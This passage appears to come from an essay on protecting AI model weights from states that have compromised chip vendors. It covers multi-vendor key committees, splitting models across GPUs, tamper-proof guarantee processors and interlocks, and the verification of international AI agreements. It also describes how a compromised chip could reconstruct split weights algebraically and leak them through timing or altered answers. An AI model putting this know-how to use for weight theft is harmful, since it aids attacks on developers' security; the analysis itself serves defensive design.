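The tests used technology from two vendors. In the mixed committee of four servers, three used Intel technology (one SGX and two TDX) and one used technology from Hygon, a Chinese processor maker. The committee tolerated one compromised server, and any two shares were enough to recover the secret, so a state that had infiltrated Intel could have obtained three shares, one more than it needed. The tests measured speed, and the mixed committee was about as fast as one made up of a single type. A real deployment would need a wider choice of suppliers.

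### Splitting the model itself

A committee can protect the key to the model's weights until release, but then a GPU has to use the weights. TeeDAO covers only CPUs. Could a developer also divide the model, with some layers on Nvidia GPUs and the rest on AMD accelerators?

Each chip needs its own layers in readable form, so a state with Nvidia's keys would get only the layers on Nvidia's chips. Splitting the model between two vendors therefore limits the loss, but it also gives the state more targets. If each vendor has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently, the probability of losing the whole model falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the probability of losing at least part of it rises to 9.75%.

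Nobody can say in general how much part of a model is worth to a thief. A thief with half the layers might train replacements for the others at a fraction of the original cost. A compromised chip would help, because the data it sends to the missing layers and receives back is useful for training the replacements.

A more elaborate split would leave neither chip with any readable weights. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying an input *x* by a table of weights *W*. The developer could choose a random table *A*, set *B* = *W* − *A*, and give *A* to one vendor's chip and *B* to the other's. Since

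*Wx* = *Ax* + *Bx*

the chips can calculate their halves separately and add the results. Neither *A* nor *B* alone reveals anything about *W*.

But both chips see *x* and much of the result, which arrives as the input to the next layer. In the simplest case, if *x* contains *d* numbers, a chip that has recorded *d* sufficiently different inputs and their results can solve for *W* with ordinary algebra. For a large model, *d* is around 10,000, and the model would process that many tokens in a few long documents. Hiding *x* as well would prevent this, but it requires multi-party computation, which is far too slow for a large model.

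Splitting a model across vendors' hardware is therefore most useful against an attacker who has brief access to one vendor's hardware. It protects less against a state that can watch one of the chips for weeks. The developer would also have to send data between different vendors' machines for every token, without the fast links that connect GPUs from the same vendor.

### Hardware that rival states could both trust

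All these arrangements divide control over signatures, but none of them shows that the signed chip is trustworthy. If someone has weakened the random-number generator in a GPU's design, several honest organisations could certify every GPU correctly and log every certificate, and the flaw would remain. To deal with such a flaw, the parties have to inspect the hardware or find a way to use it without trusting it.

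Researchers who study international agreements on AI have thought about this most, because they assume that the United States and China will not trust each other's chips. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned one of the most detailed proposals, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor would check how the chip is used and sign statements about it, for example that training a model used no more than a certain amount of computing. The processor's design would be open for anyone to study.

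#### Who would hold the keys

Petrie and colleagues do not specify who would hold the keys. They say control over the rules a device enforces could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Updates would need signatures from several parties, as in the counting program described above.

For the devices' own keys, Petrie and Aarne note that the manufacturer would normally supply the table of genuine public keys. They suggest that each party monitoring production instead publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them. A key that appeared only in Nvidia's table would be suspect. This avoids a shared signing key, and no party can block the others by refusing to sign. It requires each party to have someone at the factory.

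Shared control also gives the key holders power over the chips' users. Petrie and Aarne consider making devices stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, perhaps every three months, which would force owners to install updates. Nvidia warned about this kind of remote control in 2025, although here several parties would hold it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a basic mode that nobody could revoke, but concede that nobody could patch a flaw in that mode without the users' cooperation.

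#### Who would inspect

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how an international body, the main states, or both could supervise the whole production process. Cameras would record the factories, and each major bloc would have someone on site at all times. An organisation other than the manufacturer would test the guarantee processors, and chips would be assigned to laboratories at random.

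Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail, including images of its circuits. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the probability of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

That might be enough to deter a state from building a secret training cluster, which takes thousands of chips, but it does little to protect the owner of a model's weights. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a model might require only one compromised device, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

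If the states could not agree on one design, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would work only while the two processors' outputs matched. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. This two-of-two rule has the same weakness as the last row of the table above, because either bloc could stop the device by changing its processor's output. Aarne and Petrie suggest similar redundancy for the enclosure, with one bloc's inside the other's.

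#### Containing a chip that nobody trusts

The most useful idea for a weight owner is what Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, which would put the guarantee processor on the only path for data into and out of the GPU. The processor could encrypt everything that leaves, so the parties could treat the GPU as a sealed box whose contents they can't check.

Petrie and Aarne propose the interlock to verify how chips are used, but it should also make leaking weights harder for a GPU. Malicious firmware could still copy the weights into outgoing traffic, but the interlock would encrypt that traffic again with keys the state didn't have. The GPU would have to use a much narrower channel, such as the timing of its messages or small changes in the model's answers. The weight owner would have to trust the interlock, which handles readable data, but it would be simpler than the GPU and have a public design.

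They think the network card is the most practical place for it, because other companies can replace that part without Nvidia's help, and Amazon already uses its own cards in some Nvidia systems. But a network card doesn't see data that a GPU writes to the memory of its own server. To stop that leak, the protective case would have to surround the whole server, not only the GPU.

The case is a weak point in every version. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest US government rating for physical protection, all small cryptographic devices. An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which its case must let out. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though nobody outside government knows what it would cost per device.

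#### What exists so far

In April 2025 the project had a prototype that measured a chip's power use. Petrie and Aarne estimated that, if integration went smoothly, a larger effort costing $10 million to $100 million could produce in two to four years a version that attached to existing accelerators. They expected that if chipmakers had to build the feature into new GPUs, those GPUs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading-edge development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a shorter estimate of 18 months of concerted work, but only for convincing prototypes. No AI accelerator on sale in 2026 is publicly known to include such a device.

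In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely separate ways to check how states use AI chips, and warn that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested under attack. They call untrusted suppliers a severe security problem for methods that rely on the chip itself. Their list of unsolved tasks includes checking that a scanned chip matches the code that describes its circuits, and developing well-reviewed open designs for secure boot and confidential computing that leading chipmakers would adopt.

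The methods closest to ready use rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They could also help uncover a compromised vendor, since an engineer who had signed a false certificate under orders might tell someone. Baker and colleagues caution that the methods' effectiveness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips. Where these can't give enough assurance, it requires the chips to be switched off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. States could prevent forbidden training this way, but it wouldn't help a developer that rents GPUs, because the developer needs them on to run its model.
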